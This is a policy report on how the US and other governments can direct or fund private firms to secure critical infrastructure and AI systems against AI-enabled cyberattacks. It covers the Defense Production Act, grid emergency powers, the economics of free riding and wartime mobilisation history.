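# Government-directed mobilisation of industry to secure critical infrastructure and AI systems

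## What mobilisation is and why cyber defence might need it

Mobilisation is a time-limited effort in which a government sets a national goal and directs private firms' labour, production or money towards it, by order, contract, subsidy or organised agreement. The term comes from wartime, when governments had car makers build tanks and aircraft. In 2026 the US government began something similar for the computers behind critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health, such as electricity, water, banking and communications. On 25 November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) grouped the administration's programmes under one heading.

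Mobilisation may use regulation, procurement and voluntary partnerships, but it adds a national goal, some kind of deadline, and a government say over people and money that firms would otherwise have used differently. Regulation has no end date, and firms must work out how to comply and pay for it themselves, as when banks are required to keep backups. In ordinary procurement, a government buys things for its own use, such as laptops for a ministry. A voluntary partnership has a common aim, but a firm can leave when taking part no longer suits it.

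### How far a government can go

The government's say over what firms do can be slight or nearly total. In the lightest form, convening, officials bring firms together, pass on information and broker agreements without requiring firms to do anything. Gold Eagle, which the US government launched in July 2026, mostly works this way. CDO Magazine describes it as a centralised clearing house, a body that collects reports of software flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and sends them to those who can fix them. The White House (2026) presented it as a use of "existing authorities and resources", so its launch gave officials no new power to compel anyone.

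With funding, the government pays some or all of the cost, and the owner still decides whether to accept. Project Armor, a five-year Energy Department programme of assessments and upgrades at energy sites, probably counts as funding, judging by MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026), though that depends largely on how the department and the owners share the cost. Contracting gives the government more control, because it specifies the work and can withhold payment if the supplier does not deliver. A mobilisation contract may also serve people other than the buyer. For example, a state might pay a software company to repair a product that thousands of water plants use but no ministry does.

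A government can also order organisations to act, which removes their right to refuse. US federal agencies must now fix certain particularly dangerous flaws within three days, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, but that order applies only inside government. For private firms, the best-known American power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require firms to fill certain orders before others. At the far end of the scale, the state operates the system with its own staff. The US government already does this with its own networks, though running a private power grid or an AI company would be very different. A federal hiring scheme called the US Tech Force has recruited nearly 500 private-sector engineers to modernise and secure the government's networks.

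On this scale, the American effort is light. EdexLive's wire report *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* lists four parts of the November announcement, which are a reorganisation of White House cyber teams, new staff, help for operators in keeping services running through major disruptions, and work with technology companies to test advanced AI models. Most of these are either changes within government or invitations to firms, so the government is so far pursuing the goal of a mobilisation mostly through partnership.

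### Who owns the systems, and how they fail

The government relies on invitations because of who owns the infrastructure. *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and executives, says American critical infrastructure is "typically in private hands". *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by Andrew Faulhaber of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that private firms need not cooperate with the government outside a few regulations, contracts and emergency powers. There are also many firms involved. More than 7,000 power plants feed the three grids of the continental United States, and they are only part of the energy sector, which is one of 16 official critical infrastructure sectors. Many water systems belong to towns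 and local districts, so the operator (the company or public body that runs a piece of infrastructure) may be a town office with a handful of staff.

Much of what these operators run is operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and factory tools. When it fails, a valve can stay open or a turbine can overspeed, whereas a failure in office computing costs a firm data, time and money. The equipment often lasts for decades and operators cannot restart it at will, so a software update that an office installs overnight may wait for a plant's next planned shutdown.

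A problem in a company's office systems can still stop its physical operations. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The pipeline itself could have kept running. PCAST found that its operators did not understand well enough how the office and pipeline systems were connected, and they halted flows on 5,500 miles of pipe as a precaution.

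A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is the program or series of steps that uses it, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A patch protects a system only once it is installed, and many break-ins go through flaws for which a patch has long existed. Hardening is broader than patching. It covers any change that makes a system harder to break into or keeps it working after a break-in, such as manual controls that let a water plant deliver clean water when its computers are down.

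### Why a sensible owner spends too little

Suppose an outage would cost a power company $10 million in repairs and lost sales, and cost its customers $200 million in spoiled stock and idle factories. A measure that lowers the chance of that outage by ten percentage points is worth $1 million to the company, a tenth of its own loss, and $21 million to the company and its customers together. If the measure costs $5 million, a well-run company turns it down, and society forgoes a net gain of $16 million.

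Economists call the customers' share an externality, an effect on others that does not appear in the decision-maker's own accounts. The figures here are invented, but Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, a trade association, also writes that much of the benefit of any firm's security is an externality the firm cannot capture. He is arguing for public incentives for his members, so the claim serves their interests, but the arithmetic supports it. The gap shrinks where customers can sue or switch suppliers, though most households can do neither with their water company.

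Owners may also undercount their own $10 million. Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government energy laboratory, writes in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that connecting equipment to networks is cheap and good for margins, while the value of resilience is almost impossible to measure until somebody needs it. Elected officials face a similar problem. "It is hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses," said Moira Bergin, a Democratic staff director on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, in MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*.

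### Weakest links and best shots

Firms also depend on one another, which makes security partly a public good, meaning it benefits people whether or not they help pay for it. This encourages firms to free ride by leaving the cost to others. How much they are likely to free ride depends on how their separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer examined this question in 1983, and Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied it to computer systems. Varian uses the example of a walled city. If every builder strengthens a single wall, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts. If attackers climb over the wall at its lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best shot, meaning the greatest single effort.

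In Varian's model, each firm benefits if the system works and bears a cost for each unit of effort it contributes. The probability that the system works depends on the sum, the minimum or the maximum of all the firms' efforts. Each firm adds effort until the next unit would cost more than the extra reliability is worth to it. In the minimum, or weakest-link, case, no firm gains by exceeding the least careful one, so reliability is no higher than the level that suits the firm with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. In the sum and maximum cases, the firm with the highest ratio makes all the effort, up to the level that suits it, and the others free ride.

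Suppose a system's reliability is P = 1 − e^(−x), where x is effort, so that each unit of effort helps less than the one before, and each unit costs 1. A bank that values a working system at 20 would choose 95% reliability, and a small water company that values it at 4 would choose 75%. If both need the same system and the lower effort determines its reliability, they get 75%, while the level that maximises their joint gain is about 92%. That level would leave the water company about 0.4 worse off and the bank about 2.2 better off. The state could order the water company to meet the higher standard, or pay it to do so with money from those who benefit, and the total gain would be the same. Varian proposes a legal standard of due care. If the system fails, a firm that fell short of the standard pays the other's losses, and a firm that met it owes nothing.

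The theory supports compulsion less than it first appears to. Varian shows that when all firms are identical, the best voluntary outcome in the weakest-link case is efficient, however many firms there are. The best voluntary outcome falls short of this when firms differ, and when their costs differ, adding firms makes the system less reliable. Firms also face a coordination problem, because each will match a careless partner's low effort, so low effort by all of them can be stable. Convening the firms may be enough to solve this. It can raise the bank and the water company to 75%, the most the water company would choose voluntarily, but raising them to 92% takes money or an order.

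Best-shot problems may need the state more than weakest-link problems do. Finding a flaw in widely used software and writing the patch is close to a best-shot task, since one capable team can do it for everybody, whereas each operator has to install the patch on its own machines. In laboratory experiments where participants moved one after another, Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. Laboratory subjects are very different from utilities, but the result is a reason not to assume that voluntary effort will fail first in the weakest-link part of the problem, installing patches.

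Suppose a service depends on ten linked firms, each 95% likely to hold against an attack, and stops if any one of them fails. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Making one firm invulnerable raises this only to 63%, which is why extra spending looks so unrewarding to a single firm. Bringing all ten to 99% raises it to 90%. These figures apply only if the firms fail independently. If they all run the same flawed product, they will tend to hold or fail together, making failures less frequent but much more severe.

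Redundancy raises the chance that all ten firms keep operating more than vigilance does. If each firm has a separate fallback that also works 95% of the time, that chance rises to about 98%. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a partial shift in US policy towards making any single component less critical. However, a fallback that shares the main system's software may share its flaws, so Steffenson wants engineers to make the most catastrophic failures impossible to cause by digital means.

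### What AI changed in 2026

Varian also added an attacker to the model. If the defender's cost of effort, relative to its stakes, is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's relative cost is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. AI lowers both sides' costs, so the outcome depends on whose costs fall first.

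Attackers seem to have benefited first from advances in AI in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, measured a 73% success rate for Mythos on expert-level hacking exercises, a result that CSIS cites. Defenders can use such models too, but they still have to test each patch and install it in a running plant, and that work has not sped up as much. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian agency that protects federal networks and helps operators, has since warned that attackers are using AI agents to speed up and widen their campaigns. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for collective action. *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled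 Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (James Coker, 2026) reports their warning that time to prepare was running short.

Most of this evidence shows what AI systems can do rather than how much damage has been done, and several of the companies warning of the threat sell the remedy. The US government wrote on 2 December that "SI advances do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (The Blaze, *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems*, 2026). SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI since September. Recent outages do not prove much either. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a nationwide halt to flights on a badly configured router. The argument for hurrying is that repairs take years, while attackers' tools are improving in months.

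### Three positions on what the state should do

Some want the government to direct industry firmly. Their best argument is the water company in the example, because a firm with little to gain will not reach the standard that others need unless someone forces it to. CSIS's Faulhaber complains that CISA, the national coordinator in a cyber emergency, lacks clear power to direct even other government bodies, and he wants a more authoritative lead agency. Derek Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported on a proposal to make AI a separate critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge. Both proposals stop well short of ordering private firms to patch, and for industry Faulhaber mainly recommends joint exercises, shared intelligence and funding. Capacity is the weak point of this position. IBTimes UK reported that CISA lost about a third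 of its workforce after the start of Trump's second term and by late November had added only a little over 200 people to critical roles.

Others would have industry lead, with the state helping. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reports that some operators had by then lost faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them. In Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, the alliance argues that firms are already upgrading at an unprecedented pace and that every change can interrupt a service, which favours careful testing by people who know the equipment. Clinton would have the state reward firms that meet a recognised standard,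 through its purchasing and through protection from lawsuits, and offer grants to small operators. The difficulty is that the alliance's members, nearly 50 leading companies before its November expansion, are large firms with the most to lose from an outage and the most money to prevent one. In a weakest-link system, the firms that matter most are those with less to lose and less money, and Clinton grants that they lack capital.

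A third group would restrict emergency powers, because such powers outlast emergencies. Congress passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War, and presidents were using it for medical supplies seventy years later. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force four decades on. *Lobotomizing the Defense Brain*, *Lobotomizing the Defense Brain*

A working paper from the F. A. Hayek Program at the Mercatus Center criticises economists for habitually treating state-provided defence as always a good and never a harm. The potential for harm is a particular concern in cyber defence because a mobilisation is supposed to end, and nobody can say when software will stop having flaws. An order that gives officials access to a software company's code or an AI developer's models until the mobilisation ends could therefore last indefinitely. People who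 share this concern want narrow powers that lapse unless the legislature votes to renew them, and they object much less to the government convening or funding industry.

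## Legal powers to direct private firms

The Defense Production Act already lapses unless Congress votes to renew it, as critics of emergency powers ask, but Congress keeps renewing it. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) counts 53 reauthorisations since 1950. A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date for most of the Act from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the stopgap funding law on 2 September, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In early December 2026 the Act is still in force, but most of it is due to expire within days. The provisions with no expiry date include its protection for firms that obey orders and its power to sponsor agreements among firms.

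The president can use the Act only for "national defense", but the Act defines that term to include energy production, homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Critical infrastructure includes systems "whether physical or cyber-based", so an administration can use the Act to defend against hackers without a war or a declared emergency.

The Defense Production Act once had seven titles, and three remain. One of the titles no longer in force let the government requisition property. The current Act contains no express power to seize or run a company. The president holds most of the Act's powers and has delegated many of them to departments, including Commerce for most industrial goods and Energy for energy. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump let the two departments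 each use certain energy powers independently.

### Title I: whose order comes first

Under Title I, the buyer puts a priority rating on an order, which legally obliges the supplier to fill it before unrated orders. The supplier must accept the order if it normally sells the product, and must reschedule other customers' orders if that is the only way to deliver on time. It must also put the rating on any orders it places with its own suppliers for the work, so the obligation passes down the supply chain. If two rated orders conflict, one with a higher grade of rating, which the government reserves for its most urgent programmes, takes precedence over one with the ordinary grade.

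Commerce's regulations let a firm charge its normal price for a rated order, but not a higher price because the order is rated. The firm can refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. A firm that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual can go to prison for up to a year. If obeying an order makes a firm break a contract with another customer, the Act shields the firm from damages, so that customer bears the loss.

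Most ratings are routine. The Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, according to Baker, mainly on contracts that its suppliers wanted. Emergency managers also use it after hurricanes. The first Trump administration used it 18 times in the second half of 2020 to direct raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments.

Title I also gives the president a stronger power, allocation, to decide how firms share out materials, services and facilities. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the need cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Presidents Trump and Biden both made such findings about pandemic supplies.

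### Title III: paying for capacity

Prioritising some orders over others does not help much when supply is short. Title III lets the government pay firms to produce more, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. A purchase commitment can be enough to get a factory built, because it assures the owner of a buyer. Firms can decline the money.

Before using Title III of the Defense Production Act, the president must find, among other things, that industry "cannot or will not" provide the capacity in reasonable time without help, and that Title III is the most cost-effective way to meet the need. Congress must receive notice of large loans and guarantees. Purchases and subsidies require an act of Congress once spending on a shortfall passes $50 million (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

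But presidents can waive many of these conditions in an emergency, and have done so. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarises a determination on petroleum production and refining that waived the statutory requirements. Trump's energy determinations of April 2026, which included the electricity grid, also relied on Title III.

Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 financial year, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the 2027 financial year alone.

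### Title VII: information, agreements and people

Title VII includes three powers that a cyber mobilisation might use. One lets officials survey an industry and, if necessary, subpoena its records, to find out who makes what and where supply is weak. Firms can ask for their information to be kept confidential, but the president can override that if he finds secrecy would harm national defence. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that using this survey power in peacetime "would intrude inappropriately" on business owners and workers.

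The government can also sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors. Rival firms that divide up work or share production plans normally risk breaking antitrust law. Under the Act, the attorney general can approve an agreement after finding that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. Firms that keep to the agreement's terms then have a defence against antitrust suits.

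Trump invoked this power for munitions makers in June 2026, during the war with Iran. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said he wanted companies to discuss "nasty issues in the supply chain". Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* puts the preparation time at nine months. Software makers facing a wave of newly discovered flaws could not wait that long, so they would need an agreement in place beforehand. It might cover how they share information about attacks and divide repair work.

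Finally, the president can bring in experienced people without paying them, and can train a reserve of executives to join the government in a crisis. The reserve was active in the 1950s and then fell into disuse. The Obama administration revived it, Baker writes, "but with little apparent impact". Baker thinks the government could use the power to bring in AI specialists without matching their salaries. But they would probably still be on a company's payroll, which would create a conflict of interest if they helped decide which companies get contracts.

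### What the Act can do for cybersecurity

Suppose CISA wants 5,000 industrial firewalls for water plants within three months, but the manufacturer has a six-month backlog. Title I suits this case. CISA places a rated order at the normal price, and the manufacturer moves it to the front of the queue and rates its own orders for chips so that they arrive in time.

The government can also place rated orders for engineers' time. For example, it can order 200 days of work from a security company that sells its engineers' services by the day, to help power companies after an attack. Title I of the Defense Production Act does not apply to employment contracts, so engineers can still resign from a company that is bound by such an order.

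Priority orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act make other customers wait. If an order diverts firewalls from hospitals whose networks are as exposed as the recipient's, the country gains little. Title I helps most when officials know which customers need protection most urgently, or when the displaced orders can safely wait.

If the government wanted a power company to fix a known flaw in its own network within days, Title I would be a poor fit because the company does not sell that work. Commerce's regulations generally let a firm refuse an order for a service that it performs only for its own use. An administration might argue that its power to allocate "services, and facilities" covers the company's engineers and control rooms. The company could reply that allocation means sharing out scarce supplies, and that telling an owner how to run its network is regulation. Courts have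 given little guidance. Baker found surprisingly few lawsuits under the Act outside foreign investment, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s.

Title III suits this problem better. Its loans and guarantees are explicitly open to providers of critical infrastructure, and protecting existing services is one of the permitted purposes. The government could lend a utility money to replace vulnerable equipment. But the utility would have to agree, so the Act can provide money to the small water company in Varian's weakest-link problem but does not require it to meet the higher standard.

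### Applying the Act to AI companies

The same distinction applies to AI companies. Baker suggests that the government could claim priority for general-purpose chips and cloud computing, which companies already sell. It could also place a rated order with an AI developer to use its model to search software for flaws, ahead of other customers' work. An order that the developer protect its own model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would face the same difficulty as the order to the power company.

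Baker would reserve allocation for events such as a war or a rival country's decisive breakthrough in AI. He wants the Act debated early, mainly so that officials can find the gaps in the law and companies can know what to expect before a crisis.

President Biden used the survey power in an October 2023 executive order to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training, their safety tests and how they protected their weights. Critics objected that Congress had written the power to study industrial supply, and that Biden was using it to regulate a new technology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

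In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act much more forcefully. It wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either use the Act to compel it or label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that restricts a company's defence business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that the two threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

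Anthropic did not give way, and the deadline passed without the Pentagon invoking the Act. Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. The lawsuits concerned the government's refusal to buy from Anthropic, so they did not address whether the Act could have forced the company to sell.

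The government would have had a reasonable case, because Anthropic already supplied Claude to the military and Title I lets the president require any firm he finds capable of doing the work to accept an order. Anthropic could have answered that its limits on use were part of its regular terms of sale, and that it did not sell a model without them. The government's argument looks stronger for an order to deliver an existing service sooner, and Anthropic's for an order to retrain a model or remove its safeguards.

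Supporters of compulsion also argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful military uses are acceptable. Opponents reply that a government able to override any contract term could compel a company to supply a model for purposes that Congress has never debated. Companies that fear such orders may also avoid government work altogether, and the American cyber programmes of 2026 rely heavily on AI developers taking part voluntarily.

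### The quarrel over the Act, and its reform

Supporters of the Act point to the pandemic. In spring 2020, hospitals ran short of masks and gowns while the government used its powers only sparingly. Baker contrasts this with the Biden administration's "friendly" use of the Act in 2021, when officials worked out with industry what firms needed and then used ratings to help Merck produce Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. On this view, the Act works best when firms want to help but contracts, shortages or competition law hinder them.

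Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. There is ample evidence for this. Biden used the Act for clean energy, and Trump has used it for gas, oil and minerals. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported on the pattern of Trump's spending, most recently on a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

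Grabow's complaint is mostly about Title III, where the danger is favouritism rather than coercion because firms choose whether to take the money. Tighter rules on ratings would not reduce that favouritism. Officials running a cyber programme under Title III would also be tempted to favour some firms when choosing which utilities or security companies to fund.

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would extend the DPA to September 2031 and change its spending and compulsory powers. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

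Davidson's (2026) *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* would add a version of the reform to the annual defence bill. The emergency condition appears in its subsection on controlling civilian distribution, so it would probably not apply to ordinary ratings. They would face only a slightly stricter test, because an order would have to be "necessary" for national defence, not just "necessary or appropriate" as now. The amendment would also end control of civilian distribution after a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days, and keep the government's stake in any company it invests in under the Act below 15%.

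The bill is more permissive on spending. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million would no longer need an act of Congress, and those above $100 million would require only notice to Congress. The bill would also raise the amount the Act's fund can carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion. It would improve oversight by removing the president's power to waive notice of large loans and guarantees, but someone who shares Grabow's worries would have to accept notice in place of a vote on large purchases and subsidies.

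Congress has not passed the reform. In August, the Congressional Research Service found no matching Senate bill, and in mid-November staff were still negotiating the defence bill. Greenberg Traurig notes that any unfinished bill lapses when the new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027.

### Orders to operators about their own systems

Governments that want a utility to repair its own network usually need a law written for operators. In the United States, section 215A of the Federal Power Act covers electricity. The president must first declare a grid security emergency, which can be an actual or imminent cyberattack, physical attack, electromagnetic pulse or geomagnetic storm. The energy secretary can then, without a hearing, order owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure to take emergency measures. For example, the secretary might order a power company to disconnect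 a compromised control system and run the equipment by hand.

Each order under Section 215A lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it if the president finds that the emergency continues. The section is therefore much better suited to stopping an attack than to replacing old equipment over many years. Federal regulators must provide a way for companies to recover prudent costs that their normal rates do not cover. If obeying an order causes a company to break a reliability standard, this does not count as a violation.

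The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue a security directive to pipeline, railway and airline operators without the usual public consultation if its head decides that transport security requires immediate action. It used this power on pipeline companies after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in 2021. A directive expires after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. Unlike a section 215A order, it can require lasting changes to an operator's systems, and the operator normally pays for them.

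Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 allows the home affairs minister to authorise officials, during an incident, to demand information from an operator or direct it to take particular steps. The minister must be satisfied that the incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or security, and that no existing regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. For a direction to act, the operator must also be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself, and the steps must be proportionate and technically feasible.

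If a direction would not work, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, can intervene in response to a cyber incident. It can enter an operator's systems, analyse them and change or remove software, but the prime minister and the defence minister must both agree first. An operator with few staff might welcome the help, but a large one might fear that outsiders unfamiliar with its equipment would cause an outage, so the law treats intervention as a last resort.

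British ministers have separate powers for different sectors. Under the Water Industry Act 1991, for example, they can direct water companies in the interests of national security or to limit the effects of a civil emergency. The Communications Act 2003 lets them restrict telecoms companies' use of equipment from particular suppliers. In 2022 the government used this power to direct 35 companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

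The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025. As introduced, the bill would let a minister direct operators in several sectors, including energy, water and data centres, when a threat to their systems endangers national security.

| Power | Trigger | Who must act | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Defense Production Act, Title I | The president or a delegate considers an order necessary or appropriate for national defence | Any firm capable of filling it | Until the firm fills the order; Title I expires on 11 December 2026 | Federal courts; reports to Congress |
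| US: Federal Power Act, section 215A | The president declares a grid security emergency | Owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure | Up to 15 days, renewable | Federal courts; notice to Congress |
| US: TSA security directive | The TSA's head finds that transport security needs immediate action | Transport operators, including pipelines | 90 days unless the board ratifies it | Oversight board; federal appeals courts |
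| Australia: directions and intervention | A serious incident, when other regulation is inadequate | Operators of critical infrastructure | Authorisation of up to 20 days; the minister can issue another | Courts, but outside the main judicial review statute |
| UK: Water Industry Act 1991 | National security or a civil emergency | Water companies in England and Wales | Until the minister withdraws it | Courts; Parliament normally receives a copy |
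| UK: Communications Act 2003 | National security, if the direction is proportionate | Public telecoms providers | Until the minister withdraws it | Courts; Parliament normally receives a copy |

The short time limits in the table constrain governments less than they seem to, because officials can often renew an order. In May 2025, for example, the Energy Department used another part of the Federal Power Act, section 202(c), to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open for 90 days, and it renewed the order in August and November. The TSA has renewed its pipeline directives every year since 2021. The TSA's oversight board provides a second opinion, but nearly all its members are cabinet secretaries or other senior officials of the same administration.

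## Ways to organise a mobilisation: four models and their results

A government with the legal power to direct or pay firms still has to choose who runs the effort, what leverage that person has over firms, and how to tell whether the work is succeeding. Four earlier efforts made these choices differently. The War Production Board controlled American industry's raw materials during the Second World War. Before 2000, a small White House council persuaded firms to repair a date error in their computers. Operation Warp Speed paid drug companies to develop and make Covid vaccines. The only effort that faced hackers was Singapore's, which in 2025 sent government staff into the networks of the country's telecoms companies to expel spies.

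### The War Production Board: command over materials

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board on 16 January 1942, less than six weeks after Pearl Harbor, and put Donald Nelson, an executive of the retailer Sears, in charge. The historian Alan Gropman writes in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that Nelson held the board's powers himself and the other members only advised him. He could set production policy for every department, allocate materials and factories, make any producer accept a war order, and requisition property. His staff grew to about 20,000.

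One of Nelson's first orders stopped car production. The last car left the line on 10 February 1942, and the industry went on to make more than half of the country's wartime aircraft engines, 80% of its tanks and tank parts, and all of the Army's trucks.

The armed services paid for most of this out of their own budgets. In spring 1942 Nelson let them keep placing their own contracts, which typically repaid a firm's costs and added a fixed fee of about 5%. Most firms therefore had reason to want the contracts they worked under, and the government kept compulsion in reserve. But the services could now order more than the economy could make. The War Department had unneeded factories built, and it converted locomotive plants to make tanks when locomotives were scarcer than tanks. Gropman doubts that Nelson had a realistic alternative, because the services would have fought any attempt to take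 over their buying.

When orders exceeded the available metal, officials relied on priority ratings, forerunners of those in the Defense Production Act. The grades ran from A-1 through B and C, and a supplier had to fill higher-rated orders first. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) explain in *The Paradox of Planning* that the system stopped working because too many orders were rated A-1. An official who gave every contract an A-1 could not be blamed if one was late. Main contractors could rate their orders to subcontractors, and they also tended to choose A-1.

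Suppose a mill can make 100 tons of steel and has orders for 150. If 40 tons carry an A-1 priority rating, the managers know what to make first. If 140 tons carry it, the rating hardly helps, and it becomes what people at the time called a "hunting license" for materials. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added grades above those. By the following spring the system had broken down. The underlying problem was that people could issue top ratings without giving anything up.

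In November 1942 the Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which replaced ratings with allotted quantities of metal. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) named carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium as the controlled materials. Subcontractors listed the metal in each unit of their products, and main contractors added up these lists and sent the totals to the agency they worked for, such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission. Each agency then told the Board what it needed for the coming quarter. The Board compared the requests with expected supply and gave every agency a share.

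The agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed on part of theirs to suppliers. Each order carried an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, until it reached a mill. Cheating carried a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as under the Defense Production Act today. Asking for everything at once no longer worked, because an agency that wanted more copper for one programme had to take it from another.

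Agencies still exaggerated their needs. For the last quarter of 1943 they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. The Board allotted 16.9 million, about 86% of the request but still more than it expected the mills to produce. The number of agencies with a claim also grew, from seven in the original plan to fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

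The plan controlled less than the Production Requirements Plan, which it replaced. Under the earlier plan, the Board had tried to decide how much of a long list of materials each manufacturer could buy, but it had too few staff to do so. The new plan covered three metals and left most of the detailed choices to agencies and contractors. Even so, it did not become compulsory until July 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that the planners' files were full of documents about the search for people who understood materials and would move to Washington.

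Accounts differ on whether the plan raised production. The Board's index of munitions output, measured at constant prices, rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, and the journalist Eliot Janeway and many later historians credited the plan for the increase. Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at the monthly figures and found that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Using statistical tests, they also found that growth in total output sped up in January 1942 and slowed around the end of 1943, but did not change when the plan began. They argue that factories took time to build and that markets did much of the coordinating.

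The monthly data make it hard to believe that the plan rescued the war effort. Agencies may have trimmed impossible programmes as soon as they knew that allotments were coming, which would not show up as a jump in July. Still, the evidence that the ratings failed is much stronger than the evidence that the plan that replaced them succeeded.

The Board's authority faded before the war ended. Nelson had great formal powers but little support from Roosevelt, who kept creating rival agencies. In May 1943 the president set up the Office of War Mobilization above the Board, under James Byrnes, who worked in the White House and had the president's confidence. Although victory was an obvious end point for the mobilisation, officials then fought over when to start winding it down. Nelson wanted to let some factories return to civilian goods as orders fell, but the Army feared that this would slacken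 the war effort and forced him out in summer 1944.

A cyber mobilisation can't free up capacity the way halting car production freed factories. The work is mostly repair, which the people who run a system have to do while keeping it running, and their progress can't be measured by a monthly count, as tank production could. Allotments might still suit a few scarce things that officials can count, such as days of specialist engineers' time. The lesson about ratings applies more directly. If officials can mark every flaw as urgent without giving anything up, operators will soon ignore the mark.

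### The Year 2000 council: convening with disclosure protection

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. A bank's program might miscalculate interest, or reject a card that expired in "00". In February 1998 President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion under John Koskinen, a former senior official in the federal budget office. The council had a small staff, members from more than 30 federal agencies, and over 25 working groups for sectors such as finance, telecoms and electricity.

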